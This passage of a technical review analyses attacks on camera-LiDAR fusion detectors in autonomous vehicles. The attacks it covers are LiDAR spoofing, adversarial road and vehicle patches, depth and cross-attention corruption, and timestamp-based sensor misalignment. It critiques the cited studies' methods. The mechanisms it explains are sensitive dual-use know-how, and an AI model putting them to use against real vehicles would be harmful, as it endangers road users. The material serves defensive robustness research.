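Relying on the camera detector helps against false LiDAR points. If the camera detector finds nothing on an empty stretch of road, the software does not search there for a car, so it does not report a phantom made only of LiDAR points. This helps explain why LiDAR spoofing done without regard to the camera image usually failed in Hallyburton and colleagues' tests. Two of the three fusion detectors that resisted it were frustum designs. The third joined features from both sensors, so a detector can resist this spoofing without searching only in frustums.

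The networks assume that each frustum contains exactly one object of interest, so if a projected pattern makes the camera detector report a car on empty road, they may fit a 3D box to background points in the same direction. The software also passes the detector's class label to the network that selects the points. If the detector labels a real car as a pedestrian, that network could search for points shaped like a person.

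The assumption that each frustum contains one object also matters when false points share a frustum with a real car. Qi and colleagues found that when two real people were in one frustum, the network could mix points from both. If the second object is a phantom, the system may put its single box on the phantom and leave the real car without one.

Qi and colleagues also describe an extension that proposes search regions from a bird's-eye view of the LiDAR data. The LiDAR could then reveal a car that the camera had missed. But false LiDAR points could also start a search, so the extension could weaken the protection against phantoms.

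| Attack | Point painting | Frustum PointNet |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses a real car | Detector still receives the car's points | Software does not search for the car |
| False LiDAR points on empty road | Detector receives a car shape with background scores | Software does not search the false points |
| False car in the image only | Car scores attach to existing points | Software searches for a car among background points |
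| Real car's LiDAR points deleted | Camera scores have no points to attach to | Software searches, but finds no points on the car |

### Coordinated false data in Cross-Modal Phantom

The attacks so far each falsify data from only one sensor. If an attacker could place a false object at the same position in both sensors' data, a point-wise fusion system would receive car-shaped points with car scores, just as it does from a real car. Khan and Hasan (2026) set out to test this idea in *Cross-Modal Phantom*.

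One proposed attack projects an infrared pattern to create an object in the camera image and sends false signals to the LiDAR to create matching points. The false image and points must line up in space and arrive close enough in time for the software to combine them. The attacker therefore needs a good estimate of the vehicle's calibration and must adjust the projection as the vehicle moves.

Khan and Hasan simulated the result without any such equipment, by adding an image patch and a cluster of LiDAR points to recorded KITTI scenes. They used the calibration matrices to align the patch with the points. They added a car to 200 scenes and a pedestrian to another 200, each at a random but plausible place 20–40 m ahead. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported the right class with a confidence above 0.5 and its box overlapped the intended position.

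| Added object | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Mean confidence of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Total | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan attribute the lower rate for pedestrians to their smaller, sparser clusters. That is plausible, but with 200 attempts each, the difference of five percentage points could also be chance. The confidence scores differ more clearly. The median for successful pedestrian phantoms was 0.56, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would have rejected at least half of them.

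Because the researchers inserted the false data directly, the experiment left out the hardest parts of a real attack. In their related survey, Khan and colleagues list several, including ambient light, infrared-blocking filters in automotive cameras, overexposed pixels and the timing of LiDAR pulses. They present their simulation as a test of what would happen if an attacker could overcome these obstacles.

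### Did the camera patch make a difference?

Khan and Hasan's experiment doesn't show that the camera patch contributed to the detections, and the detector may not have used the camera at all. The experiment therefore doesn't support their conclusion that agreement between the sensors can deceive a fusion system.

As published, PointPillars takes no camera input, and Hallyburton and colleagues classify it as a LiDAR-only detector. The painted version needs an image network and a first layer that accepts the extra values.

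Khan and Hasan describe the target system as a pipeline of this kind, but in the experiment they call the detector "a pre-trained early-fusion pipeline utilizing PointPillars" and elsewhere a pre-trained PointPillars model. They do not name an image network or say how many values the detector received for each point. They projected LiDAR points onto an image, but that step alone does not give the detector any image data.

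The survey by Khan and colleagues includes a version of the test on one scene, where the detector reported a phantom pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. The survey describes a different target system, which merges features from the two sensors, commonly on a bird's-eye-view map. The detector in the experiment is again a "PointPillars fusion model", and the survey doesn't explain how image data entered it.

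If the detector was the standard PointPillars, the image patch could not have affected the result, and the 85.5% would then measure how often a LiDAR detector reports realistic clusters of LiDAR points as objects. If the detector was a painted version, the patch may have helped, but the published figures cannot establish how much. Khan and Hasan report no control run with the false points alone, the patch alone or the two out of alignment.

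Earlier results suggest that false points alone could produce a similar figure. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception*, about 60 false points fooled PointPillars, a lidar-only detector, in 83.6% of attempts. With more than 80 points, success rates levelled off at around 85% for all three detectors tested. The tests are not directly comparable, because these phantoms were only 5–8 m away, were all vehicles and had to exceed each detector's default confidence threshold.

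Distance alone probably does not explain the similarity. When Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points 30 m away, LiDAR-only detectors detected a false object nearly as often as at close range, even with a defence that checked whether laser beams had passed through the detected object.

Khan and Hasan took the added objects from KITTI training scenes, which may also have raised the success rate, because a detector pre-trained on KITTI may have learned from the same cars and pedestrians. Even without that overlap, a good detector should report a dense, realistic cluster of car points. A high success rate could therefore reflect normal detection rather than a failure specific to fusion.

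A proper comparison would repeat the same 400 scenes without the image patch, using a detector confirmed to take camera data. If the success rate stayed near 85%, agreement between the sensors would have added little. A large fall would support Khan and Hasan's explanation. Moving the patch elsewhere in the image would then test whether the false objects must line up or the patch works wherever it appears.

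## Intermediate fusion: how corrupted features enter the shared map

Point painting attaches camera scores to LiDAR points, so it cannot detect a car whose points are missing. A BEVFusion-type network builds a separate ground map from the camera images, so the camera can provide evidence of a car where the LiDAR measured nothing. False image data can enter the shared map in the same way, even where the LiDAR correctly measured an empty road.

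### From two encoders to one map

The network processes each frame in six steps:

1. **Encoding.** One network turns the camera images into features, and another does the same for the point cloud.
2. **Lifting.** The camera branch estimates the distance to whatever appears at each image location and places that location's features at that distance in 3D.
3. **Grid alignment.** The software adds up the lifted features above each cell of a ground grid. The LiDAR features occupy a grid with the same cells.
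4. **Concatenation.** The network joins the two lists of features for each cell. If the camera map has 80 channels and the LiDAR map has 256, the joined map has 336.
5. **Convolution.** Further layers combine each cell's channels with those of neighbouring cells.
6. **Detection.** The last part of the network, the detection head, turns the merged map into boxes, classes and confidence scores.

The lifting step follows Lift-Splat-Shoot, a camera-only method that Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, describe as a foundation for later BEV models.

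For a real car 20 m ahead, both maps normally contain car features in the same cells. If an attack deletes the car's LiDAR points, the LiDAR features in those cells resemble those of empty space, but the camera features remain. The detection head can still detect the car if the network weights them heavily enough. If an attack instead adds a phantom car to the LiDAR data, the merged cells contain LiDAR features of a car and camera features of a road.

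A false car in the image has more effect here than in point painting, because the camera branch can put car features into the cells 20 m ahead even when no LiDAR points form the shape of a car.

### How one sensor changes a merged cell

For a single cell, the merging step has the form

z = φ(W_C · c + W_L · l + b)

where c and l are the camera and LiDAR features, W_C and W_L are the weights the network learned for them, b is a learned constant and φ is a nonlinear function. A common choice for φ is the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A real convolution also adds weighted features from the neighbouring cells.

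If an attack changes the camera features by Δ, the result becomes

z′ = φ(W_C · (c + Δ) + W_L · l + b)

The LiDAR term is the same as before, but the merged value may not be. Suppose one channel combines a LiDAR feature that responds to upright surfaces, with a weight of 1, and a camera feature that responds to bare road, with a weight of −1. Over a real car the LiDAR feature is 3 and the camera feature is 0, so the merged value is 3. If a falsified image raises the camera feature to 3, the merged value falls to 0. Later layers receive only that 0, which makes the error hard to trace to the camera. (Features in trained networks rarely have such clear meanings.)

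The change can also disappear. If the weighted sum was −5 and the altered camera feature adds 4, the sum is still negative and the rectifier outputs 0 in both cases. With a rectifier, the merged value never changes by more than the weighted change in the input:

|z′ − z| ≤ |W_C · Δ|

Cheng and colleagues make a similar argument using a simplified network with two image features, three LiDAR features and no nonlinear function. When they alter one image feature, each of the three merged features changes by the alteration multiplied by its weight. They conclude that an attack on one sensor can taint every merged feature. However, a rectifier or a weight of zero may leave some merged features unchanged. They also point out that the attack would fail if the network passed on only the unaltered image feature.

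The same calculation applies to false LiDAR data, with Δ added to l instead of c. Neither sensor's features can override the other's unless training happens to produce weights that have this effect.

### How far an altered cell can spread

A 3×3 convolution computes each output cell from nine input cells, the cell itself and its eight neighbours. One altered input cell can therefore change nine output cells. A second layer can carry the change one cell farther in every direction, and so on. After n layers, the affected square is 2n + 1 cells wide and contains

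(2n + 1)² cells

| 3×3 layers | Cells that one altered cell can affect | Width if each cell is 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5 m |
| 4 | 81 | 4.5 m |
| 7 | 225 | 7.5 m |

An attack on a whole car can alter about 9 × 4 cells on this grid, the area covered by a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. After four layers, changes in those 36 cells can reach a block of 17 × 12, or 204, cells. Four layers are too few for a change to reach a cell 3.5 m to the side, about one lane away, but seven are enough. Many networks also reduce the resolution of the map partway through, so each later layer covers more ground.

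These figures are upper limits, and most of the effect usually stays closer to the altered cell. With equal weights and no nonlinear function, the effect on each cell depends on how many routes lead to it from the altered cell. After four layers, 361 routes lead back to the altered cell's own position, but only one leads to each corner of the 81-cell square. The central 25 cells receive 77% of the total effect. Trained weights are unequal and may strengthen the effect in some directions and cancel it in others.

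Even a change that reaches another object's cells may not alter the detections. If a car's confidence score falls from 0.73 to 0.70 and the software accepts anything above 0.3, the car stays on the object list. The same fall could remove a car whose score was already close to the threshold. The size of the feature change also does not reliably predict its effect. Zhuo and colleagues found that small feature changes could greatly reduce accuracy in a camera-only network based on Lift-Splat-Shoot.

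### Camera features at the wrong distance

An attack can corrupt the merged map just by changing the camera branch's estimate of how far away a car is, without making the car look like something else.

Lift-Splat-Shoot does not choose a single distance for each image location. It assigns a probability to each distance in a fixed list and divides the features among them accordingly. The camera features in ground cell g are

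C(g) = Σ α(p, d) · f(p)

where f(p) is the feature at image location p, α(p, d) is the probability that its content lies at distance d, and the sum covers every combination of p and d that falls in the cell.

Suppose the network gives the back of the stopped car a 0.8 probability of being 20 m away and a 0.2 probability of being 30 m away. If a falsified image swaps those probabilities, the car's features at 20 m fall to a quarter of their previous strength and a strong copy appears at 30 m. The copied features may still describe a car well, but they lie along the same line of sight, so those that were 1 m to the right of the vehicle's centre line at 20 m are now 1.5 m to the right.

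The merged map then has LiDAR features of a car at 20 m, with weak support from the camera, and camera features of a car at 30 m, where the LiDAR measured road. The detection head might report the real car with a lower score, place it too far away or report a second car. If the attack makes the camera's depth estimate uncertain rather than wrong, the camera features spread thinly over many cells along the line of sight and may not resemble a car anywhere.

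The convolutions can compensate for small errors. On a grid of 0.5 m cells, a 10% distance error shifts the camera features of a car 20 m away by four cells, and four 3×3 layers can still combine them with the LiDAR features. At 60 m, the same 10% error shifts them by 12 cells, too far for those four layers.

A network could use LiDAR distances to guide the lifting step. That would correct many ordinary errors, but false LiDAR points could move genuine camera features to the wrong cells, and both sensors would appear to place the object at the same wrong distance.

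Distance estimation may be a weak point. Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the conversion from camera view to BEV map especially vulnerable to corrupted images. The depth-estimation results in Zhou and colleagues' blur tests are consistent with this, but they do not show how often a misplaced feature in a fused map leads to a missed car.

### Fusion by cross-attention

TransFusion and DeepInteraction, two networks published in 2022, combine camera and LiDAR features through cross-attention instead of joining two aligned maps cell by cell. Cross-attention computes how strongly each location in one set of features should influence a candidate object.

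A list of numbers called a query represents the candidate. Each location in the feature map provides a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. The weight of location j is

a_j = exp(q · k_j / √m) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √m)

and the candidate receives

o = Σ_j a_j · v_j

where q is the query, k_j and v_j are the key and value at location j, and m is the number of entries in the query. The weights always add up to 1, so a location can gain influence only if others lose it.

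Suppose the model compares a query for the stopped car with three image locations, one on the car and two on the road. The match score in the table is q · k_j / √m. An attack changes the image at one road location so that its key matches the query better than the car's key does.

| Image location | Match score before | Weight before | Match score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 0.91 | 3 | 0.12 |
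| Altered road | 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Other road | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

The car's features have not changed, but their weight has fallen from 0.91 to 0.12. In a real network, a query may compare thousands of locations, and the network can restrict it to the area where the object should appear. A false feature far from the car would then have no influence on it.

An attack can also corrupt a value without changing the weights. If the value at location j changes by Δ, the candidate's information changes by a_j · Δ, so a false value does more damage at a heavily weighted location.

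If the attack corrupts the query itself, every match score can change, and the network may then collect genuine features from the wrong part of the scene. Cheng and colleagues explain that TransFusion and DeepInteraction create their queries from LiDAR features, using the fused features to choose where to sample them. A dense LiDAR phantom can therefore produce a query, which then collects image features from the empty road. Those features may or may not lower the phantom's score enough for the network to reject it.

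If an attacker deletes a car's LiDAR points, the fused features might still lead the network to sample the car's position, because they include camera data. But the query created there would start from LiDAR features that contain little or no trace of the car. If the network keeps only a fixed number of the strongest candidates, it may not create a query there at all.

Some networks use both convolution and attention. The BEVFusion versions that Cheng and colleagues tested merge their maps by convolution, then use attention in the detection head, with queries taken from the merged map. A corrupted cell in that map can alter both a query and the features the query retrieves.

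### Patches on the road and on a car

Cheng and colleagues compared these networks by adding adversarial patches to nuScenes images while leaving the LiDAR data unchanged. In one experiment, they put a patch measuring 2 m by 2.5 m on the road, 7 m in front of a stationary vehicle. They designed it on the first 245 frames of the scene and tested it on the next 245. In the other experiment, they put a 1 m square patch on the back of a vehicle ahead in a different scene.

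They call the two BEVFusion systems BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU.

| Network | mAP without road patch | mAP with road patch | Target vehicle's score without patch | Score with patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |

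The road patch hid objects that it didn't touch. On BEVFusion-PKU, it reduced average precision for pedestrians from 0.990 to 0.242. TransFusion and DeepInteraction, which use cross-attention, were unaffected by the road patch, but the patch on the vehicle reduced their scores even more than those of the BEVFusion networks.

Cheng and colleagues found that the image encoders were a more likely cause of the difference than the BEV map, where both vulnerable networks merge their features. Those two BEVFusion networks used Swin Transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, while TransFusion and DeepInteraction used ResNet, which works mainly with small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet encoder, its sensitive image areas became more concentrated on objects. With Swin Transformer, the corruption had probably spread across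 the image features before the network lifted them into the map. This evidence comes from one retrained network, so it does not rule out some contribution from the later layers.

The patch's effect also depended on its distance from the vehicle. In another test on BEVFusion-PKU, a larger road patch reduced mAP by 59% to 71% when it was 7–9 m away. The reduction fell to 9% at 9.5 m and to less than 1% at 10 m. The network's connections were the same at every distance, but the patch covered fewer pixels when it was farther away. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s would cover the last 9 m in 0.6 seconds.

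A patch on the target itself can work from farther away. In simulation, a 1 m square patch reduced DeepInteraction's score for a vehicle 15 m ahead from 0.655 to 0.146. A 0.5 m square patch reduced it only to 0.626. The tests stopped at 15 m, so they do not establish how either patch would affect the score for the stopped car at 20 m.

### Earlier frames in the current map

Many networks reuse earlier sensor data because a single LiDAR sweep is sparse and a single set of images may miss a partly hidden object. Reusing old data can prolong the effect of false data, but it can also preserve evidence of a real object.

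*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested BEVFusion with nine earlier LiDAR sweeps plus the current one, and DeepInteraction with ten earlier sweeps. The software moves the older points to correct for the vehicle's motion, then labels each point with its age. LiDARs typically complete 10 to 20 sweeps a second, so nine earlier sweeps cover about 0.45 to 0.9 seconds.

If a spoofing attack adds a phantom object and then stops, its last false points remain in BEVFusion's input for nine more sweeps. A vehicle at 15 m/s travels 7 to 14 m in that time. The false points make up a smaller share of the input with each new sweep, so the detector may stop detecting the object before the last of them leave.

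At the start of a removal attack, the older sweeps still contain the stopped car's genuine points. Because the car is stationary, correcting for the autonomous vehicle's motion puts those points in the right place, whereas points from a moving car would form a trail. The detector may therefore keep detecting the stopped car briefly, until the last genuine sweep leaves the input.

Other networks carry forward a BEV feature map. BEVFormer, a camera-only network, calculates a new map from the previous map and the latest images:

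h_t = Φ(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here h_t is the stored map, x_t is the latest camera data and Φ is the learned update. This design sets no fixed limit on how long an error can stay in the map. For example, if each update kept 80% of the old map and took 20% from the new frame, about a third of an error would remain after five clean frames and about a tenth after ten. A trained update could keep some features much longer and discard others immediately.

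Cui and colleagues found evidence that the history matters. They placed an adversarial traffic cone in recorded scenes and calculated how it would have appeared in earlier camera images and LiDAR sweeps, because earlier frames could preserve evidence of the cone even when its current appearance misled the detector. How they constructed the LiDAR history affected both how well the detectors found an unaltered cone and how well the attack appeared to work. For BEVFormer, the attack hid the cone more effectively when its design accounted for how earlier frames affected the stored map.

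Those attackers had full access to each detector, and the object's appearance or shape was false throughout the sequence. The experiments therefore support the idea that earlier frames influence the current result, but they do not measure how long the effects of a brief spoofing attack would last.

In a related study of camera noise, Zhuo and colleagues measured how accurately four versions of a network marked vehicles on a BEV map, using IoU multiplied by 100.

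| Information used | IoU × 100 |
|---|---|
| Current corrupted frame only | 15.53 |
| Current frame and history, combined by attention | 20.17 |
| Current frame and history, combined by repeated updates | 22.31 |
| Prediction from history, without the current frame | 30.11 |

Using past frames improved the result, but the network performed best when it ignored the corrupted current frame. The researchers warn that combining past and current frames directly can spread the corruption, particularly when the disturbance continues. Ignoring the current frame is also risky, because a prediction based only on past frames cannot include a car that has just entered the scene.

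### LiDAR data that arrive late

A delay creates conflicting features even when every measurement is genuine. Zhang and colleagues used a recorded nuScenes scene to feed BEVFusion a LiDAR stream that was one second behind the camera images. The network misplaced some objects and missed others, including a vehicle 10 m ahead. They present the test as a proof of concept and illustrate it with a single scene, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often the same delay would make BEVFusion miss vehicles.

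If a vehicle travels at 15 m/s towards a stopped car now 20 m away, a LiDAR measurement from one second ago puts that car at 35 m, while the camera branch puts it at 20 m. The two sets of features are then 30 cells apart on a grid with 0.5 m cells. The software can correct the stopped car's position if it knows the true age of the LiDAR data.

In earlier robustness tests, researchers usually assumed that data from different sensors were less than half a second apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack could cause longer delays by slowing the processing of one sensor's data, and they cite some earlier attacks that caused delays of more than eight seconds. Such an attack needs less precision than spoofing because it does not have to create or remove a particular object. Ordinary faults can cause a similar mismatch in the other direction, for example when Autoware's BEVFusion program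 reuses an old camera image.

Another way to create the mismatch is to falsify the time attached to the data. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) describe software that pairs a camera image with a LiDAR sweep if their timestamps differ by no more than a set tolerance:

|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

The rule checks the reported times t_C and t_L, not when the sensors captured the data. An attacker inside the vehicle's network can therefore label an old sweep as recent, and the software will pair it with a new image. The fusion layers then receive a contradiction similar to one caused by spoofing, although changing the timestamp is not itself spoofing.

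Shahriar and colleagues delayed the LiDAR input to MVXNet, another camera-LiDAR network, by five frames. MVXNet then moved its boxes towards the objects' earlier positions and missed some objects. Across their tests, which also included BEVFusion, a one-frame LiDAR delay reduced mAP for cars by up to 88.5%.

A car can stay on the object lists and still contribute to the 88.5% figure if its reported position is wrong. At 10 sweeps a second, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between sweeps. If a network follows the delayed LiDAR and reports a 4.5 m stopped car 1.5 m too far away, the IoU is 0.5. An evaluation that requires an IoU of 0.7 would count the box as a false detection and the car as missed, even though the software had reported a car in roughly the right place.

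## Which sensor an intermediate-fusion network relies on

Sensor dominance is the degree to which a fusion network follows one sensor more closely than another when they disagree. In an intermediate-fusion network, dominance comes from the weights learned in training, so engineers don't set it directly. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, describe these weights as "neither characterized nor auditable". Researchers therefore estimate dominance by changing one sensor's data and measuring how much the output changes.

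### Weights that suit honest data

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors on recorded driving data. If LiDAR measures distance more accurately than the camera in those recordings, the network can reduce its errors by relying more on LiDAR. The recordings normally contain no attacks, so training does not limit how much one spoofed sensor can change the output.

A weighted average of two distance measurements shows the problem. Suppose the errors of the camera and the LiDAR are independent, average zero and have typical sizes σ_C and σ_L. The average with the smallest mean squared error is

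d = w · d_L + (1 − w) · d_C, with w = σ_C² / (σ_C² + σ_L²)

where d_L and d_C are the distances from the LiDAR and the camera. If the typical errors are 0.1 m for the LiDAR and 2 m for the camera, w is 0.9975.

This works very well for an unspoofed measurement of a stopped car 20 m ahead. But if an attack moves the car's LiDAR points to 30 m, the average becomes 29.98 m, even though the camera still measures 20 m. The 10 m disagreement is five times the camera's typical error, which should raise suspicion, but a weighted average doesn't check for disagreement. A neural network could learn to do so, but only if similar disagreements occurred in training and handling them improved accuracy.

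An equally large camera error would move the average by only 2.5 cm. That might suggest that attacks on the less trusted sensor are harmless, but detection works differently. The network also has to decide whether an object exists, and for that it adds up evidence. Suppose its confidence in a car is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = −1 + l + 0.5c

where l is the LiDAR evidence and c is the camera evidence. A clearly measured car gives l = 3, and in ordinary images c lies between −1 and 1.

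| Camera data | c | s | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image, favourable | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary image, unfavourable | −1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| No camera data | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Adversarial image | −8 | −2 | 0.12 |

Switching off the camera hardly changes the confidence, but the network applies the same weight to values of c that never occur in unspoofed data. Spoofing a sensor that adds little to accuracy can therefore still hide a car, and a test that only switches the sensor off would not reveal this.

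As early as 2019, *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* addressed this weakness with a training objective that balances the damage from corrupting each source. The objective is based on an analysis of linear fusion models.

### Accuracy gains and attack damage

Cheng and colleagues attacked the camera because it seemed the less important sensor. They collected the published accuracy of five networks trained with LiDAR alone and with both sensors. The table compares the gain from adding the camera with the damage from a patch on a target vehicle.

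| Network | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, both sensors | Gain from camera | Fall in target's score with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.088 | 69% |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.045 | 79% |
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.034 | 89% |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.030 | 76% |
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.007 | 83% |

The camera added almost nothing to DeepInteraction's accuracy, yet changing the image reduced the target's score by 83%. BEVFusion-MIT, which gained the most accuracy from the camera, lost the least to the patch. Five networks and one target vehicle are too few to establish a trend, but the accuracy gain clearly did not predict how much the patch lowered the score. One reason may be that the LiDAR-only versions are separately trained networks, so comparing them with the fusion versions shows how much the camera improves the achievable accuracy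 rather than how much a trained fusion network uses the camera.

Cheng and colleagues also randomized the values of some pixels or the positions of some LiDAR points, changing one sensor at a time. Randomizing the LiDAR points reduced accuracy considerably more. This fits the usual view that LiDAR matters more for 3D detection, but random pixels rarely push a network's features in one consistent direction, whereas an attacker designs a patch to do so.

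Cui and colleagues compared random and designed colour changes. For each detector, they coloured a traffic cone to avoid detection, then gave other copies of the cone random colours that changed the image by about the same amount on a standard measure of visual difference.

| Detector | Original cone | Random colours | Designed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 0.543 | 0.563 | 0.028 |
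| BEVFusion | 0.443 | 0.450 | 0.368 |

The scores are average confidences. Random colours did not harm either detector, while designed colours made the cone almost invisible to DeepInteraction. Tests with ordinary noise can therefore badly underestimate how much an attacker can do through the camera.

### Object-sensitive and globally sensitive networks

To find out which parts of an image an attacker could exploit, Cheng and colleagues defined the sensitivity of an area A as

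S_A ∝ max_p [J(x, l) − J(x′, l)], with x′ = x ⊙ (1 − A) + p ⊙ A

Here x is the image, l is the unaltered LiDAR data and p is the pattern placed in the area. A is 1 inside the area and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. J is the mean squared confidence score of the detected objects, so it falls as the objects become harder to detect. An area is sensitive if the most damaging pattern there greatly reduces the scores.

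Finding the most damaging pattern for every area separately would take too long. The researchers instead optimised one pattern for the whole image together with a mask M, whose values from 0 to 1 control how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. They minimised

J(x′, l) + λ · mean(M²)

with M in place of A. The second term penalises changes to the image, so the mask keeps high values only where changes reduce the scores most.

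They then compared the average mask value on objects and on the background. They called a network object-sensitive if the value on objects was more than three times as high, and globally sensitive otherwise. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR, PointAugmenting and the camera-only network BEVFormer were object-sensitive. The two BEVFusion networks were globally sensitive.

The attack results matched this division. The road patch seriously harmed only the two BEVFusion networks and changed the other five networks' mAP by less than 2%.

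The patch on a vehicle worked against all seven networks, lowering the target's average score below the study's 0.3 threshold for a valid detection in each. The score fell by an average of 79% across the six fusion networks and by 90% for the camera-only BEVFormer, so the unaltered LiDAR data gave the fusion networks only a little protection.

DeepInteraction's resistance to the road patch does not show that it relies less on its camera than BEVFusion-PKU does. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels placed over two pedestrians sharply lowered their scores in both networks, but only BEVFusion-PKU also lost nearby objects. The division into object-sensitive and globally sensitive networks describes which parts of an image are vulnerable, not how strongly the camera influences the result.

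Cheng and colleagues' analysis of gradients helps explain why. In the notation of the merged map, where c_j is a camera feature and z_k is a merged feature, the effect of a small change to pixel x_i is

∂J/∂x_i = Σ_j Σ_k (∂J/∂z_k) · w_kj · (∂c_j/∂x_i)

∂J/∂z_k is how strongly the merged feature affects the scores, w_kj is the weight of the camera feature in the fusion layer, and the last factor is how strongly the pixel affects that camera feature. A pixel can have a large effect despite a small fusion weight if the other two factors are large. If the image encoder spreads information widely, a pixel on the road can affect the camera features of a distant pedestrian, even if the fusion layer gives the camera no more weight than another network's fusion layer does.

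These attacks required full knowledge of each network. The researchers ran most of them on recorded data, but they also printed a road patch designed for BEVFusion-PKU. They photographed three volunteers with a phone and used the photographs in place of the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames. The volunteers stood where pedestrians had stood in the original scene, so the recorded LiDAR data still roughly matched. The patch reduced the volunteers' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. The pattern still worked after being printed and photographed, but a vehicle's camera and LiDAR never measured the scene together.

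### Replacing one sensor's data at a time

Cheng and colleagues left the LiDAR data unchanged in their attacks, so their results cannot show which sensor dominates. Cui and colleagues tested both sensors using adversarial traffic cones. They designed one for each detector by changing the cone's colours and moving parts of its surface by up to 10 cm, then digitally inserted it 6.5 m ahead in recorded scenes. Starting with data from an unaltered cone, they replaced the image data, the LiDAR data or both with data from the adversarial cone.

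| Data from adversarial cone | BEVFusion score | BEVFusion misses | DeepInteraction score | DeepInteraction misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | – | 0.543 | – |
| Image only | 0.372 | 24% | 0.049 | 100% |
| LiDAR only | 0.241 | 64% | 0.366 | 28% |
| Both | 0.180 | 82% | 0.017 | 100% |

A miss here means that the score fell below 0.3. Replacing the LiDAR data did more damage to BEVFusion than replacing the image did, while the opposite was true for DeepInteraction. The DeepInteraction result is surprising because the network creates its queries from LiDAR features. Evidently, a candidate generated from one sensor's data can have a score that depends more on the other sensor.

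Cui and colleagues tested BEVFusion-MIT, whereas Cheng and colleagues mainly contrast DeepInteraction with BEVFusion-PKU, so a fair comparison of the two studies has to use Cheng and colleagues' results for BEVFusion-MIT. In their test, the patch on a vehicle reduced the target's score by 69% for BEVFusion-MIT and 83% for DeepInteraction. In Cui and colleagues' cone test, replacing the image reduced the score by 16% for BEVFusion-MIT and 91% for DeepInteraction. Both studies found DeepInteraction more vulnerable through the camera, but the gap was far wider for the cone.

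Differences between the attacks could explain this. Cheng and colleagues could print any pattern on their patch, while Cui and colleagues limited the colour changes and penalised departures from the cone's original palette. The 16% fall is therefore the effect of one restricted attack on BEVFusion-MIT, not an upper limit on the camera's influence.

The cone test also does not cleanly measure which sensor dominates, because a colour change and a 10 cm shape change have no common scale. A stronger shape change might have made LiDAR look dominant in DeepInteraction too. The replacement was also uneven, affecting only the front camera but every current and earlier LiDAR sweep. At least the difference in how the two models responded to colour changes did not depend on a generous colour limit. When the researchers cut the limit to a fifth, colour changes alone still reduced DeepInteraction's score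 by 76% and BEVFusion's by 15%.

### Differences between objects and tasks

A traffic cone is small and returns few LiDAR points, so a network may have learned to rely on the camera more for cones than for cars. Cao and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects.

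| Object | Camera only | LiDAR only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 16.8% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 38.7% |
| Bicycle | 14.2% | 18.5% | 21.3% | 46.0% |
| Pedestrian | 13.7% | 20.8% | 28.4% | 37.1% |
| Car | 5.3% | 19.6% | 52.1% | 23.0% |
| Truck | 2.9% | 24.2% | 46.5% | 26.4% |

Cones were the only type of object in the table that the camera detector alone found more often than the LiDAR detector alone did. A network trained on such data can improve its accuracy by relying on the camera for cones and on LiDAR for trucks. The share of objects that only the camera detector found also varied with distance. It was highest at 10–30 m, at 11.3%, where the LiDAR detector alone still found twice as many.

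These percentages describe two separate detectors and would change with a different pair. They don't measure the weights inside a fusion network. Still, they are a reason not to apply the cone results directly to a stopped car 20 m ahead, for which the network may rely more on LiDAR.

The sensor a network relies on most can also differ between tasks in the same vehicle. Shahriar and colleagues found that detection depended mainly on LiDAR, and a delay of one LiDAR frame severely degraded it. But in a network that tracks objects, a three-frame delay in the camera data reduced tracking accuracy by 73%. An attacker who cannot make the detector miss a car might still disrupt its track through the camera.

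Training also affects how much a network relies on each sensor. *LiteFusion* (2025) identifies excessive reliance on LiDAR as a weakness of conventional camera-LiDAR detectors when a sensor fails. The network in *MambaFusion* (2026), trained with sensors randomly switched off, kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR. This helps when a sensor fails, but tolerating missing data does not ensure that a network can tolerate false data. In the earlier numerical example, the network detected the car easily with no camera data but missed it when given an adversarial image.

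### Camera corruption and radar corruption

Camera-radar networks usually rely less on radar than on the camera. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference in five models without using knowledge of the networks' weights. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate depth.

The table gives the detectors' mAP before and after a selection of the changes.

| Change | RADIANT | CRN |
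|---|---|---|
| Camera: mildest vertical blur | 0.363 → 0.290 (−20%) | 0.473 → 0.407 (−14%) |
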